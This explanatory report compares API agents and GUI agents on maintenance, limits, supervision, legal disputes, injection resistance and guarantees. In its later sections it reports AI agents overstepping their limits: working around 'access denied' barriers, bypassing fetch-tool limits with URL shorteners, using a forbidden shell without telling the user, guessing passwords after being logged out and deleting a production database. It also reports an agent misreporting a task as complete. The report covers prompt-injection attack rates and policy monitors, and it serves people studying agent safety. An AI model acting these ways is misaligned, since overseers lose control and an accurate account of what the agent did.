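None of these studies tests an API agent and a GUI agent on the same change to the same service. TimeWarp and OpenApps change what is on the screen, while MCPEvol-Bench and *Experience Rot* change the functions. So a developer can't tell from their scores which agent would need less upkeep, but the studies suggest some ways to reduce it.

The most effective remedy Xu and colleagues tested was to have the agent read back what the service had stored each time the agent made a change. This more than doubled the number of model calls. Telling the agent about an update barely helped. An instruction to read the documentation helped only when it appeared next to the user's request and the documentation contained the answer.

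API developers can prevent some silent failures by putting rules in the schema and rejecting unrecognized fields. An agent can also state important values instead of relying on defaults. When the GitHub call specified a private repository, both versions of the server treated it as private.

Saved instructions need a record of the version they were written for. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls version tracking essential for stored tool use but says that developers rarely implement it. When a provider publishes versioned specifications, a program such as DeltaMCP can compare the old and new ones and update only the affected tools instead of regenerating the whole server.

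GUI agents' instructions go out of date too. Reflex's walkthrough would need rewriting if a redesign renamed the panel's menus. A shorter instruction to check every page of reviews before moving on would probably last longer.

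## How closely can people limit and supervise what the agent does?

People can set narrower limits on an API agent than on a GUI agent, because a program can check each function call before it runs. Limits on a GUI agent usually apply to a whole account, machine or website. The user, the developer and the owner of the service can all set limits, but they don't always want the same ones.

### Limits on an API agent

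Zhang and colleagues point out that a provider can protect each API endpoint separately, with its own authentication, access control and rate limit. Developers can add checks of their own. The common limits are these:

| Limit | Example | Who enforces it | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-list of functions | The agent may look up orders and give refunds, but not delete customers | Scaffolding or server | Bad use of a function on the list |
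| Permission scope | The user grants access to the calendar, but not to email | Server | Anything the scope covers |
| Read-only credential | A key that can look up orders but not change them | Server | Passing on what the agent has read |
| Parameter limit | No refund above $50 | Scaffolding or server | Small refunds to the wrong people |
| Rate limit | Ten refunds an hour | Server | Mistakes made slowly |

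Scopes are often broader than the user would like. Permission to write to a calendar, for example, may cover deleting events as well as creating them. A developer can narrow this by leaving the delete function off the scaffolding's allow-list. However, that list affects only calls that pass through the scaffolding. An agent that also has a shell and can read the access token could send the delete request directly to the server, which would still enforce its own limits.

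A rate limit restricts how much damage an agent can do before somebody notices, although it doesn't make any single call safer. With a cap of $50 per refund and ten refunds an hour, an agent that refunds the wrong customers for eight hours overnight can pay out at most $4,000.

### "Refund at most 50 dollars"

Suppose that a shop wants its support agent to give refunds of up to $50. If the agent calls a function such as refund(order, amount), the developer can enforce the rule with one line in front of it:

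```
if amount > 50: reject the call
```

The check works the same way whatever the model has read and however it justifies the refund, but the developer has to write it carefully. If the function counts in cents, a $50 limit has to be written as 5,000. If the function treats a missing amount as a full refund, the check has to reject calls that don't specify one. Two refunds of $40 on the same order would both pass, so a limit per order has to include what the shop has already refunded. Another function, such as one that cancels an order, may also return the money automatically. A developer can find most of these problems by reading the documentation.

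A GUI agent's action might be a left click at (612, 480). To apply the refund rule, a program has to know whether the Refund button is at that point and what the amount field contains then. The last screenshot may be out of date, because the agent may have typed another zero since. The agent might also press Enter, which submits many forms without a click on the button. If the page has a "Refund in full" button, there may be no amount field, and the program has to find the order's total elsewhere on the page. After a redesign, the developer may have to work all this out again.

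The developer could use a second language model to check each screenshot, but the model would sometimes misread the form. The developer could more dependably intercept the request that the page sends to the server after the click. That request normally contains the amount, so the check becomes much like the one for an API agent.

The service owner can limit both agents more easily, because their refunds reach the same server. If the API agent calls the same functions as the page's buttons, as in Reflex's shop test, one check inside the refund function would stop both. The API agent's advantage is therefore greatest for a developer who does not control the service and can check only what the agent sends.

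### Limits on a GUI agent

The main vendors give developers similar advice. Anthropic's *Computer use* recommends running the agent on a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges, keeping login details away from the model, limiting access to a list of approved domains, and asking a person to confirm consequential decisions. An earlier version of the page also recommended asking a person to confirm anything that requires affirmative consent. OpenAI's *Computer use* recommends an isolated browser or virtual machine and a person in the loop for high-impact actions, and tells developers to treat web page content as untrusted.

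Running the agent on an isolated machine protects the user's other files and programs. OpenAI tells developers to keep personal files and credentials out of the container, and its example for local experiments discards the container's files when it stops. But isolation doesn't limit what the agent does on a website where it is logged in, so it could still send a real refund, for example.

A list of approved sites can keep the agent away from the rest of the internet, but it doesn't stop an agent that can look up an order on an approved site from also refunding it there.

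For the server to limit what a GUI agent can do, the agent needs a separate account with fewer rights. If a shop gives the agent its own staff account that can view orders but not refund them, the server will reject a refund no matter what the agent clicks. The shop's records will also show which changes the agent made. This works only if the service offers accounts with different rights. Many consumer services don't, so an agent that uses a shopper's account can do whatever the shopper can.

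The advice to withhold login details is hard to follow when a task requires an account. The user can keep the password from the model by logging in first, but the model can still do anything the open session allows.

Developers can also limit which kinds of input the agent may send. In a newer version of its guide, OpenAI describes a driver, a piece of the developer's own code that reads the screen or page and performs the allowed actions. In a browser, the driver can offer the model selected operations as functions. A developer could leave out the function that opens new tabs, for example, but an agent that is allowed to click can still click the wrong button.

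### Telling an agent what to use

A developer can also write a limit into the prompt, which takes much less work, but an experiment with coding agents suggests that this is not enough. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compares GitHub's MCP server with ordinary command-line programs. The agents were given a small job on GitHub: find an issue, create a branch, apply a patch, commit the change, open a pull request and count the files in a folder.

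In an early version of the experiment, the researchers attached the MCP server in 21 runs and confirmed that it was connected, but the agents also had a shell and other ways to reach the repository. The agents used only the MCP tools in six runs. In some of the others, the agent did the whole job through shell commands, and in four it sent requests directly to GitHub's web API. The researchers then added an instruction that named the interface and told the agent to use it, but this made no material difference.

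The main experiment changed what the agents could reach. In the MCP runs, the server had its own credential and the shell had none, so GitHub's command-line program would fail if an agent tried it. The command-line runs had no MCP server. All 25 command-line runs with a record of tool calls used only the command line. Of the 17 MCP runs with such a record, 11 used only the MCP tools, three also used shell commands, one used a built-in note-taking tool, and two never called an MCP tool.

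The six in 21 result doesn't measure how often agents disobey, because attaching a server doesn't forbid them to use the shell, and the researchers give no figures for the runs with the added instruction. The perfect result for the command line is unsurprising, since those agents had no MCP tools to call. The MCP runs are more informative. Removing the credential made the private repository harder to reach through the shell, but the shell still worked for everything else and some agents used it, so a developer who wants to prevent shell use has to remove the shell.

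The same applies to the 440-task desktop study, where the rule against command-line agents editing files directly appeared only in the prompt. A developer could enforce that rule by making the files read-only for the agent.

Shortening the list of tools in the prompt does not enforce a limit on the agent either. Most of the scaffoldings sent the model descriptions of all 44 GitHub tools with every request. Hermes sent only seven descriptions, but two of them were for tools that let the agent look up and call any of the 44.

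The study's main finding was about token use, which varied widely between scaffoldings but did not change consistently between MCP and the command line. In the command-line runs, the median input for a completed task ranged from 14,660 tokens in a minimal scaffolding called pi to 410,797 in Claude Code, although the two were not tested with the same mix of models. In 13 pairs of runs with the same scaffolding and model, the MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command-line run, with a median of 0.93. Identical runs typically differed by a factor of 1.5, so the differences within most of these pairs could be due to chance. Each interface failed in three of 19 runs. On this one task, a developer could have chosen the interface that was easier to control without expecting it to use more tokens.

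It can also be unclear whether the settings offered to users are enforced. Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in AI agent, has a switch that is supposed to stop it from collecting the addresses of the sites a user visits. According to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*, users filed a lawsuit in November 2026 alleging that the collection continued after they had turned it off. No court has tested the allegation yet.

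### Approving, stopping and taking over

Before an API agent issues a refund, the scaffolding can show a person the order and amount from the call, which are the same values the server will receive. For a GUI agent, the scaffolding has to describe what a click will do. If the model writes that description, the person is approving the model's reading of the screen, which may be wrong. A fresh screenshot of the completed form is safer, as long as nothing changes between the approval and the click.

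How often the agent should ask for approval is also a problem. In Reflex's shop task, the agent had to make five changes, accepting four reviews and updating one order. If a person had to approve every step, the API agent would have asked eight times and the GUI agent about 53 times. Asking only about the five changes would be better. An API agent's scaffolding can recognize them by their function names. A GUI agent's scaffolding faces the same difficulty as with the refund button, so it either asks too often or leaves the model to decide when to ask.

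People who see many harmless requests may start to approve them by habit. A high approval rate wouldn't prove this, because most of the requests may deserve approval. A company could learn more by occasionally inserting a request that should be refused and counting how many people refuse it. People probably read five clear requests more carefully than 53 vague ones, which would favor API agents, but this is a guess and not a measured result.

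A GUI agent gives a person more time to step in than an API agent does. In the shop test, the GUI agent took almost 17 minutes, and somebody watching could have stopped it before any important click. But few people will watch a screen for 17 minutes to supervise a job they could have done themselves. The API agent needed about 20 seconds, so the scaffolding would have to pause it for anyone to step in. Stopping either agent doesn't undo what it has already done.

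The user can also take over partway more easily with a GUI agent. They can take the mouse, correct an amount or enter a code from their phone, and then let the agent continue. The scaffolding should stop taking screenshots while the user types a password, and take a new one before the agent resumes, because the screen has changed. With an API agent, the user normally has to open the application separately and find out how far the work has gone.

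### Is a GUI agent easier to follow?

Zhang and colleagues consider GUI agents more transparent because users can watch each step and intervene.

What users see of an agent's actions depends on the product. A developer can display an API agent's calls, and a GUI agent on a remote machine is invisible to its user unless the product shows the screen. Even a full set of screenshots may miss steps if the agent sends several inputs at a time.

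A call log can record a refund's order, amount and server reply in one line. A program can search a month of these lines for every refund above $40. Reviewing the same work as clicks and screenshots takes much longer. But update_order(id=1182, status=3) is unclear to a user who doesn't know what status 3 means, while the page would display "Delivered". A screenshot may also show something that nobody thought to log, such as a warning. Screens are probably easier for a user to follow during a short task, and call logs are better for checking a lot of work afterwards.

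Logs can also be incomplete. Some scaffoldings pass work to sub-agents, so Alier Forment and colleagues sent all but a few runs through a single proxy server to record everything. Even then, Hermes did not report which tools it had called when it ran on OpenAI's models.

A complete log can look normal even when something has gone wrong. In one run, the researchers had misconfigured the MCP server's credential, so GitHub rejected every call. The agent still called its tools, spent an ordinary amount and finished part of the job. It mentioned the cause only in its closing message. In another run, an agent opened a pull request, reported the right number of files and ended without an error, but it had never created the branch or applied the patch. The researchers discovered this by inspecting the repository.

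OpenAI tells developers who try its sample app to inspect the final state as well as the actions and screenshots. A shop would do this by checking its own list of refunds, which is the same whether an API agent or a GUI agent made them.

### What the service owner can control

When an agent uses an API key, the service can identify the customer or developer the key belongs to. The service can refuse to issue a key, count the calls made with it, restrict what it gives access to, and cancel it without affecting anyone else. A key can be shared or stolen, so it identifies an account more reliably than it identifies a particular agent.

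An agent in the user's own browser is harder to tell apart from the user. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, a federal appeals court's opinion, Smith (2026) describes how this works in Comet, a browser that runs on the user's computer. When the user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon, so Amazon receives requests from a customer's browser, often one that is logged in.

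An agent can identify itself in the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Perplexity's decision not to identify its assistant this way is central to its dispute with Amazon, which could have used the string to block the assistant. This method works only if the agent's developer cooperates, because the developer controls the string's content. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first blocked the assistant.

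Site owners can still detect some agents without such a label. The district court in the case noted that Amazon's employees had spent many hours on tools to detect and block Comet. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon also blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, in September 2026. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. A site that has to guess from behavior will probably miss some agents and block some ordinary customers.

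Service owners also have commercial reasons for wanting control. Amazon complains that agents bypass the personalized parts of its shopping pages. Perplexity says Amazon objects because agents don't look at advertising, according to The Indian Express's *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. A user may want an agent because it ignores advertisements, so a limit that protects the service doesn't necessarily help the user.

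### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon told Perplexity before and after Comet's release that its agent was not allowed in the store. In November 2025, it sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial, against the use of the agent on Amazon's site. The appeals court suspended the order and then overturned it on August 4.

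The federal law applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization. Judge Smith reasoned that the user accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. Perplexity received screenshots and sent back instructions, but on the evidence before the court, it did not itself enter Amazon's servers. He also warned that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals for letting the assistant shop for them.

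The ruling covers only the meaning of "access" under the two laws, on the facts before the court. The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, or whether it might exercise enough control over the assistant in other circumstances to count as entering Amazon's servers. It also said that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with customers. But Amazon would have to enforce those terms by detecting the agent or going to court, whereas it could block an agent that relied on an API by withholding the key.

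Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On September 10, the court left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint that, according to Constantin, relies more on contract law than on hacking law. In the complaint, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

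Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss Amazon's amended complaint. At a November 20 hearing, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By December 1, the judge had cut parts of the complaint but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The courts have therefore not yet settled whether Amazon can keep such an agent out of its store.

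## Which kind is safer against mistakes and hostile content?

Neither kind is safer in every respect. An API agent can usually access far less than a GUI agent, but it works faster and can repeat a mistake across thousands of records before anyone notices. Published results on resistance to hostile content differ at least as much between models as between interfaces, and the main tests don't run the same attack on both kinds of agent.

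An agent can make a mistake even when everyone involved means well, and an attacker can also manipulate it with text or images made to turn it against its user. A protection against one of these risks may do nothing about the other. For example, a clearer function description makes wrong calls less likely, but it doesn't stop an attacker from using an email to get the agent to make a valid call that sends a file to the wrong person.

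### The same mistakes in two forms

Most mistakes can happen through either interface. The examples in this table are invented.

| Mistake | API agent | GUI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | Enters customer 10428 instead of 10482 | Clicks the row above the right one |
| Wrong operation | Calls the delete function instead of the update function | Clicks Delete, which is next to Save |
| Wrong account | Uses the key for the live shop instead of the test shop | Works in a window where another account is logged in |
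| Unseen item | Reads only the first page of results | Doesn't scroll down |
| Repeated action | Sends an order again after a timeout | Clicks Submit twice |

Picking the wrong customer is easier to notice on a screen than in an API call. If an API agent sends the wrong customer number and that number belongs to another customer, the server accepts it and nothing in the call looks odd. On a screen, the customer's name is normally next to the button, so a GUI agent has a chance to see its error. A developer can give an API agent similar protection by making the function require the customer's name as well and reject a mismatch.

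A GUI agent's wrong click can have more unexpected consequences than an API agent's wrong call, because the GUI agent can reach many more controls. For example, a stray click may close the user's account. Zhang and colleagues warn that GUI agents may accidentally trigger privileged or destructive operations this way.

GUIs have protections made for people, such as undo buttons, warnings and trash folders. An API may offer one function that moves a file to the trash and another that deletes it permanently, with similar names and no warning. The GUI's protections are weaker for an agent that clicks through every warning, but a file it moves to the trash can still be recovered.

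### Reach, speed and reversibility

The damage from a repeated mistake depends on how much the agent can reach, how fast it works and how much people can undo. As a rough formula,

L = c × (1 − r) × min(N, v × t)

where L is the loss, N the number of records the agent can reach, v the number it changes per second, t the time until somebody stops it, c the cost of one wrong change, and r the share of the changes that people can reverse.

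The speeds from Reflex's shop task give an example. The API agent made five changes in about 20 seconds and the GUI agent made them in about 17 minutes, or roughly 4 and 200 seconds per change. Suppose that each agent wrongly marks orders as delivered in a shop with 2,000 open orders:

| Time until somebody stops it | Orders changed by API agent | Orders changed by GUI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 150 | 3 |
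| 1 hour | 900 | 18 |
| 8 hours | 2,000 | 144 |

The GUI agent's slowness limits the damage only if somebody is checking. Left alone, it would also get through all 2,000 orders in under five days. It also loses this advantage if the page has a "Select all" box, which lets it change every order in two or three clicks. Many APIs accept a list of records in one call, so a single wrong filter can do the same. A rate limit on calls wouldn't prevent that, but a limit on records per call would.

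If the shop can restore the old statuses from a backup, r is close to 1 and even 2,000 wrong changes do little harm. But if each change also emails the customer, the shop can't take those emails back. Speed hardly matters for a single large bank transfer, because one mistake by either agent is enough to do the harm.

### How often agents cause harm by mistake

The clearest recent figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety that OpenAI published at its release. OpenAI gave its models computer and browser tasks in realistic workplace applications, including email, project management and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, easily confused items and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely.

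OpenAI ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions for when the agent should stop and ask the user. The table shows how often things went wrong.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leak of private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
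| Unauthorized message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some outcomes have rates higher than the overall rate, presumably because OpenAI calculated each outcome's rate only on tasks where it was possible. The tasks made mistakes likely, so the rates in ordinary work should be much lower.

Without the policy, replacing Sol with Astra cut the overall rate by more than four-fifths on the same tasks. The policy helped Sol a great deal and Astra only a little. OpenAI reports no results for API agents on these tasks, so the table can't show whether an API would have prevented the mistakes. It probably wouldn't have prevented all of them, since an agent that misunderstands who should receive a file can send it to the wrong person through either interface.

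Anthropic similarly claims in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. This is the company's assessment of its own product.

### Agents that work around a barrier

Some harm comes from agents trying to get around restrictions. OpenAI tested this with workplace tasks that began just after the agent had hit a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get the job done another way in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off controls that would plausibly have stopped many of these attempts.

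What such an agent can do depends on what other ways it has to act. An agent with only eight calendar functions has few, while one with a shell or a logged-in browser has many.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Claude also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool, which retrieves web pages. Some cases involved U.S. government websites. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact.

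A public web form usually accepts an entry from anyone who can fill it in, without an API key. But the fetch tool was a defined function with limits, much like an API agent's functions, and Claude found a way around those limits too.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes an agent that could fetch web pages with a fetch tool or through the shell, but had been told not to use the shell for this. When the fetch tool could not reach a page, the agent used the shell anyway and did not tell the user. In another case, an early version of the model was accidentally logged out of a service during an evaluation. It tried common passwords and eventually found another way in that somebody had left open. Such behavior was rare, and Anthropic found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored.

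### Where hostile content gets in

Prompt injection works because a language model processes its user's request and other people's text in the same way, so either may affect what it does next. API agents and GUI agents take in different amounts of other people's text.

| Source of text | API agent | GUI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, reviews and invitations from outsiders | In a function's reply | On the screen |
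| Advertisements, comments and pop-ups | Normally absent | On the screen |
| Text that people can't see | In a reply, if the service includes it | In the page's code or accessibility tree |
| Descriptions of third-party tools | In the prompt before work begins | Absent, unless the agent also has tools |
| Text that the user pastes into the request | In the prompt | In the prompt |

If a stranger sends a calendar invitation with hostile instructions in its description, a GUI agent that opens the event sees them. An API agent sees them only if the function returns the description, so a developer whose agent just needs to find a free hour can have the function return only times. This is an advantage for API agents, but many tasks, such as summarizing an email, require the agent to read the text.

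Third-party tool descriptions are a risk mainly for API agents. The model reads a description as guidance on how to work, often in every run, even if it never calls the tool. The tool's owner can also change the description after the user approves it. Anyone who installs a third-party tool therefore has to trust its description as well as its code.

According to Anthropic, injection is especially dangerous when an agent can both access private data and act for the user. One hostile text on a public page can affect every agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. Anthropic also notes that browser agents can take many kinds of action, such as filling in forms and downloading files, and that an attacker who influences the agent can exploit all of them.

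An API agent's developer can let it read untrusted content without giving it a way to send data out. If an agent reads customer reviews but has no function that sends anything out, a hostile review can distort its summary but can't make it leak the customer list. This takes some care, because a function may be able to send data out even if it wasn't designed to. For example, an agent that can invite outside guests to a meeting can also send them text in the invitation.

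### What the system cards report

Figures published in early 2026 made GUI agents look much more vulnerable. VentureBeat reported results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. In a constrained coding environment, no attack worked in 200 attempts. Through a GUI, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and within 200 attempts the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

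Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 gives results for several newer models in three settings. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 desktop GUI scenarios. The browser tests used attacks from professional testers, with ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. The agent saw these attacks in screenshots or in the text of the page. Each cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded, first without and then with additional safeguards. All the models used extended thinking, meaning they reasoned before acting.

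| Model | Coding | Desktop GUI | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 2.09% | 7.14%, 5.11% | 31.5%, 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45%, 0.41% | 0.82%, 0.46% | 29.7%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, 0.09% | 2.25%, 1.46% | 0.93%, 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%, 0.18% | 0.54%, 0.25% | 3.70%, 0% |

The setting where an agent is most vulnerable depends on the model. Without the safeguards, Sonnet 5 did worst on the desktop and the other three did worst in the browser. Compared with Sonnet 5, Mythos 5 was about 32 times as vulnerable in the browser but less vulnerable on the desktop.

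Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded at nearly the same rate in coding and on the desktop. In coding, the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios, while all the desktop successes came from one scenario out of 14. A user whose work resembled that desktop scenario would have faced a much higher risk than the average rate.

The safeguards also differed. In coding and desktop work, a program checked what the agent was about to read and flagged apparent instructions. In the browser, Anthropic added a second program that blocked dangerous actions, which may explain why the browser went from the highest rates to the lowest.

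The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on the zero in the browser column, which is the result for the model with both safeguards. Without them, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. The article also notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved. Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote about a different test in which 6,000 attacks had failed, but still advised against using an agent in production where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

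Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the September successor to Opus 5, reports that the new model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test. But it also reports that the new model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

None of the three columns represents an API agent limited to defined functions, since a coding agent normally has a shell. The closest test is a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that covers coding, tool use and GUI work. In Anthropic's version, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used a larger version and reports 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Both companies combine the three kinds of work into one figure for each model.

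Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026, resisted these attacks less well than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that most of Haiku's remaining vulnerability was in graphical computer use. This is the one hint about how the combined figures divide, and it suggests that the GUI may still be the weaker side, at least for small models.

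### Why these rates can't rank the two interfaces

The results for Sol show how much a rate depends on the attacks used. Sol's rate is 20.0% in one system card and 27.0% in the other, although both list the same model name, benchmark name and number of attempts. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from the first part of 2026, while OpenAI used 1,810, including newer ones. Astra's 8.5% can't be compared with Opus 5's 2.0% for the same reason, and also because OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic tested its models without them.

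The coding results for Claude show a similar problem. The rate was 0% for Opus 4.6 in February and 7.03% for the newer Opus 4.8 in the July card. A harder set of attacks is at least as likely to explain the increase as a decline in the model.

The number of attempts also matters. The attack success rate against Opus 4.6 in a GUI was 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Sol's single-attempt rate in Anthropic's test was 3.1%. If every attempt had an independent 3.1% chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, but the measured rate was 20.0%. This suggests that some scenarios were easy to attack and others very hard, so the choice of scenarios can change the result considerably.

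These problems also affect the older public benchmarks. AgentDojo tests agents that call tools, while OS-Harm and RedTeamCUA test GUI agents. They use different tasks and attacks, so a lower score on AgentDojo would not show that API agents are safer. A spring 2026 comparison by VentureBeat listed AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks, as the injection test for Meta's Llama models. OpenAI had published results only for connectors, which link a model to outside services, and Google had published none.

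Developers have since dropped some of the tests most relevant to API agents. OpenAI retired its tests of connectors and function calling because recent models resisted nearly all of the attacks. Anthropic says its models have also resisted nearly all attacks on most public benchmarks. This is weak evidence that current models cope well with known attacks on function calls. But Anthropic warns that a fixed set of attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist all of them and still fail against a new one.

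A matched test of injection could have the same model read the same hostile invitation through the API and on the screen, and let the attacker adapt to each interface. The agents would need equal permissions, or the results would mix how easily an attacker can manipulate an agent with how much harm the agent can then do.

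## What can be guaranteed about each kind?

An API can guarantee more about a single action than a GUI can, and a program can block forbidden calls more easily than forbidden clicks. Neither interface guarantees that the agent will complete its task, but test runs can support a claim about its minimum success rate at a stated confidence level.

A guarantee can cover what an action does once the agent issues it, which actions can never happen, or how often the task succeeds. An agent can have one of these guarantees without the others. For example, an agent that can't make payments may still fail at most of its tasks.

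### What one action does

Suppose that a shop's agent has to pay a supplier $40 for order 1182. Through an API, the payment might be one call:

```
pay(order = 1182, amount = 40.00, key = "order-1182-payment")
```

The tool schema gives every parameter a type, such as number or text, so the server can reject a call with the amount "forty". Type checks don't catch a wrong value of the right type, such as 400.00 instead of 40.00.

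The server then has to reduce the shop's balance and mark the order as paid. It can make both changes in a transaction, so either both take effect or neither does, even if the server crashes halfway through. A transaction can't undo anything outside the database, such as an email already sent. It also normally covers only one request, so if the agent pays with one call and arranges delivery with another, a failure between the two can leave the shop with a paid order and no delivery arranged.

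A GUI agent gets much of this protection too. When it clicks "Pay", the page sends a request to a server, which can apply the same type checks and transaction. The agents differ more when the server's reply is lost.

### A payment whose reply is lost

Suppose the agent sends the payment request and the connection times out. The agent can't tell whether the request never arrived or the service made the payment and its reply got lost.

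An idempotency key prevents an API agent from making the same payment twice. The agent sends the key, a unique label for one intended payment, with its request. When the server first receives a key, it makes the payment and stores the result. If the same key arrives again, the server returns the stored result instead of paying again.

| What the agent does after the timeout | If the request never arrived | If only the reply was lost |
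|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No payment | One payment |
| Repeats the call with the same key | One payment | One payment |
| Repeats the call without a key | One payment | Two payments |
| Clicks "Pay" again | One payment | One or two payments |

An idempotency key prevents duplicate payments only if the server records the key and the payment together, because a crash between the two could still lead to a second payment. The server also has to keep the key for as long as anyone might retry. If the model generates a new key for each attempt, the server treats the retry as a new payment, so the scaffolding should create the key once and reuse it.

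A GUI agent can't add a key to a click. Some websites protect their forms similarly, with a hidden code that the server accepts only once, but the agent usually can't tell from the screen whether a site does this. Reloading the page may also produce a new code. A careful agent would check the list of recent payments before clicking again, although a pending payment may not appear there yet.

Rabanser and colleagues count retrying after a timeout as a sign of a robust agent. That makes sense when the agent is only reading data, but retrying a payment is safe only if the service can recognize the retry as a repeat.

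### The gap between the screenshot and the click

A GUI agent chooses its click from a screenshot, and the screen may change before the click arrives. In Reflex's shop test, the GUI agent took about 19 seconds per step, long enough for a busy page to change. Suppose the agent has to refund the order in the third row. If a new order appears at the top before the agent clicks, every row moves down and the click lands on the wrong order, even though the agent read the screenshot correctly.

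The scaffolding can narrow this gap by taking another screenshot just before the click and comparing the area around the target with the earlier screenshot. It can also press a named element instead of a position, which helps if the name identifies the order and isn't just "Refund". The page can still change between the last check and the click.

An API call identifies an order by its number, so the arrival of a new order doesn't change which order the call affects. But an API agent can also act on old information, such as when the customer has cancelled since the agent last read the order. Some APIs let the caller attach a condition, such as "only if this order is still at version 7". The server then checks the condition and makes the change in one transaction, so the order can't change in between. A GUI agent's click has this protection only if the page itself sends the version number.

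Some controls disappear altogether. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, give the examples of countdown links and the prompts that a computer shows briefly at startup, and propose a score for how much of the available window an agent has left when it acts:

S = (R − r + 1) / R

Here R is the number of chances to observe and act while the control is available, and r is the chance on which the agent takes the right action. An agent that acts on the second of four chances scores 0.75, and one that misses them all scores 0. The score is based on chances rather than seconds, so it doesn't depend on the hardware.

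### Which actions can never happen

Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and that OpenAI's Operator, an early GUI agent, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. To rule out such actions, a developer needs to block them from outside the model.

A policy monitor is a program that checks each of the agent's actions against a set of rules and rejects any that break them. The earlier check on refunds above $50 was a monitor with one rule. A monitor can guarantee that a forbidden action never happens if every action passes through it, the agent can't alter it, and its rules describe the forbidden actions correctly.

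*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for agents that call functions. Its rules allow or forbid a function depending on the arguments, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules for each task. It sees only the user's request and the list of functions when it writes the initial rules, so hostile text in an email or web page can't influence them.

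In the main example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial rules only let the agent search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes new rules that let the agent read emails and send Slack messages. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker, which might lead the model to propose a rule that allows the forwarding.

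Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that a policy P allows, a solver (a program that decides logical questions exactly) checks whether

A(P_new) ⊆ A(P_old)

Progent applies a policy change automatically if the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't. Any other change needs approval. Shi and colleagues prove that the set of permitted calls can never grow without approval, assuming that the user's request is harmless and that the attacker can't change the agent's own program. Their proof doesn't show that the initial rules were right or that the person approving a change will decide well.

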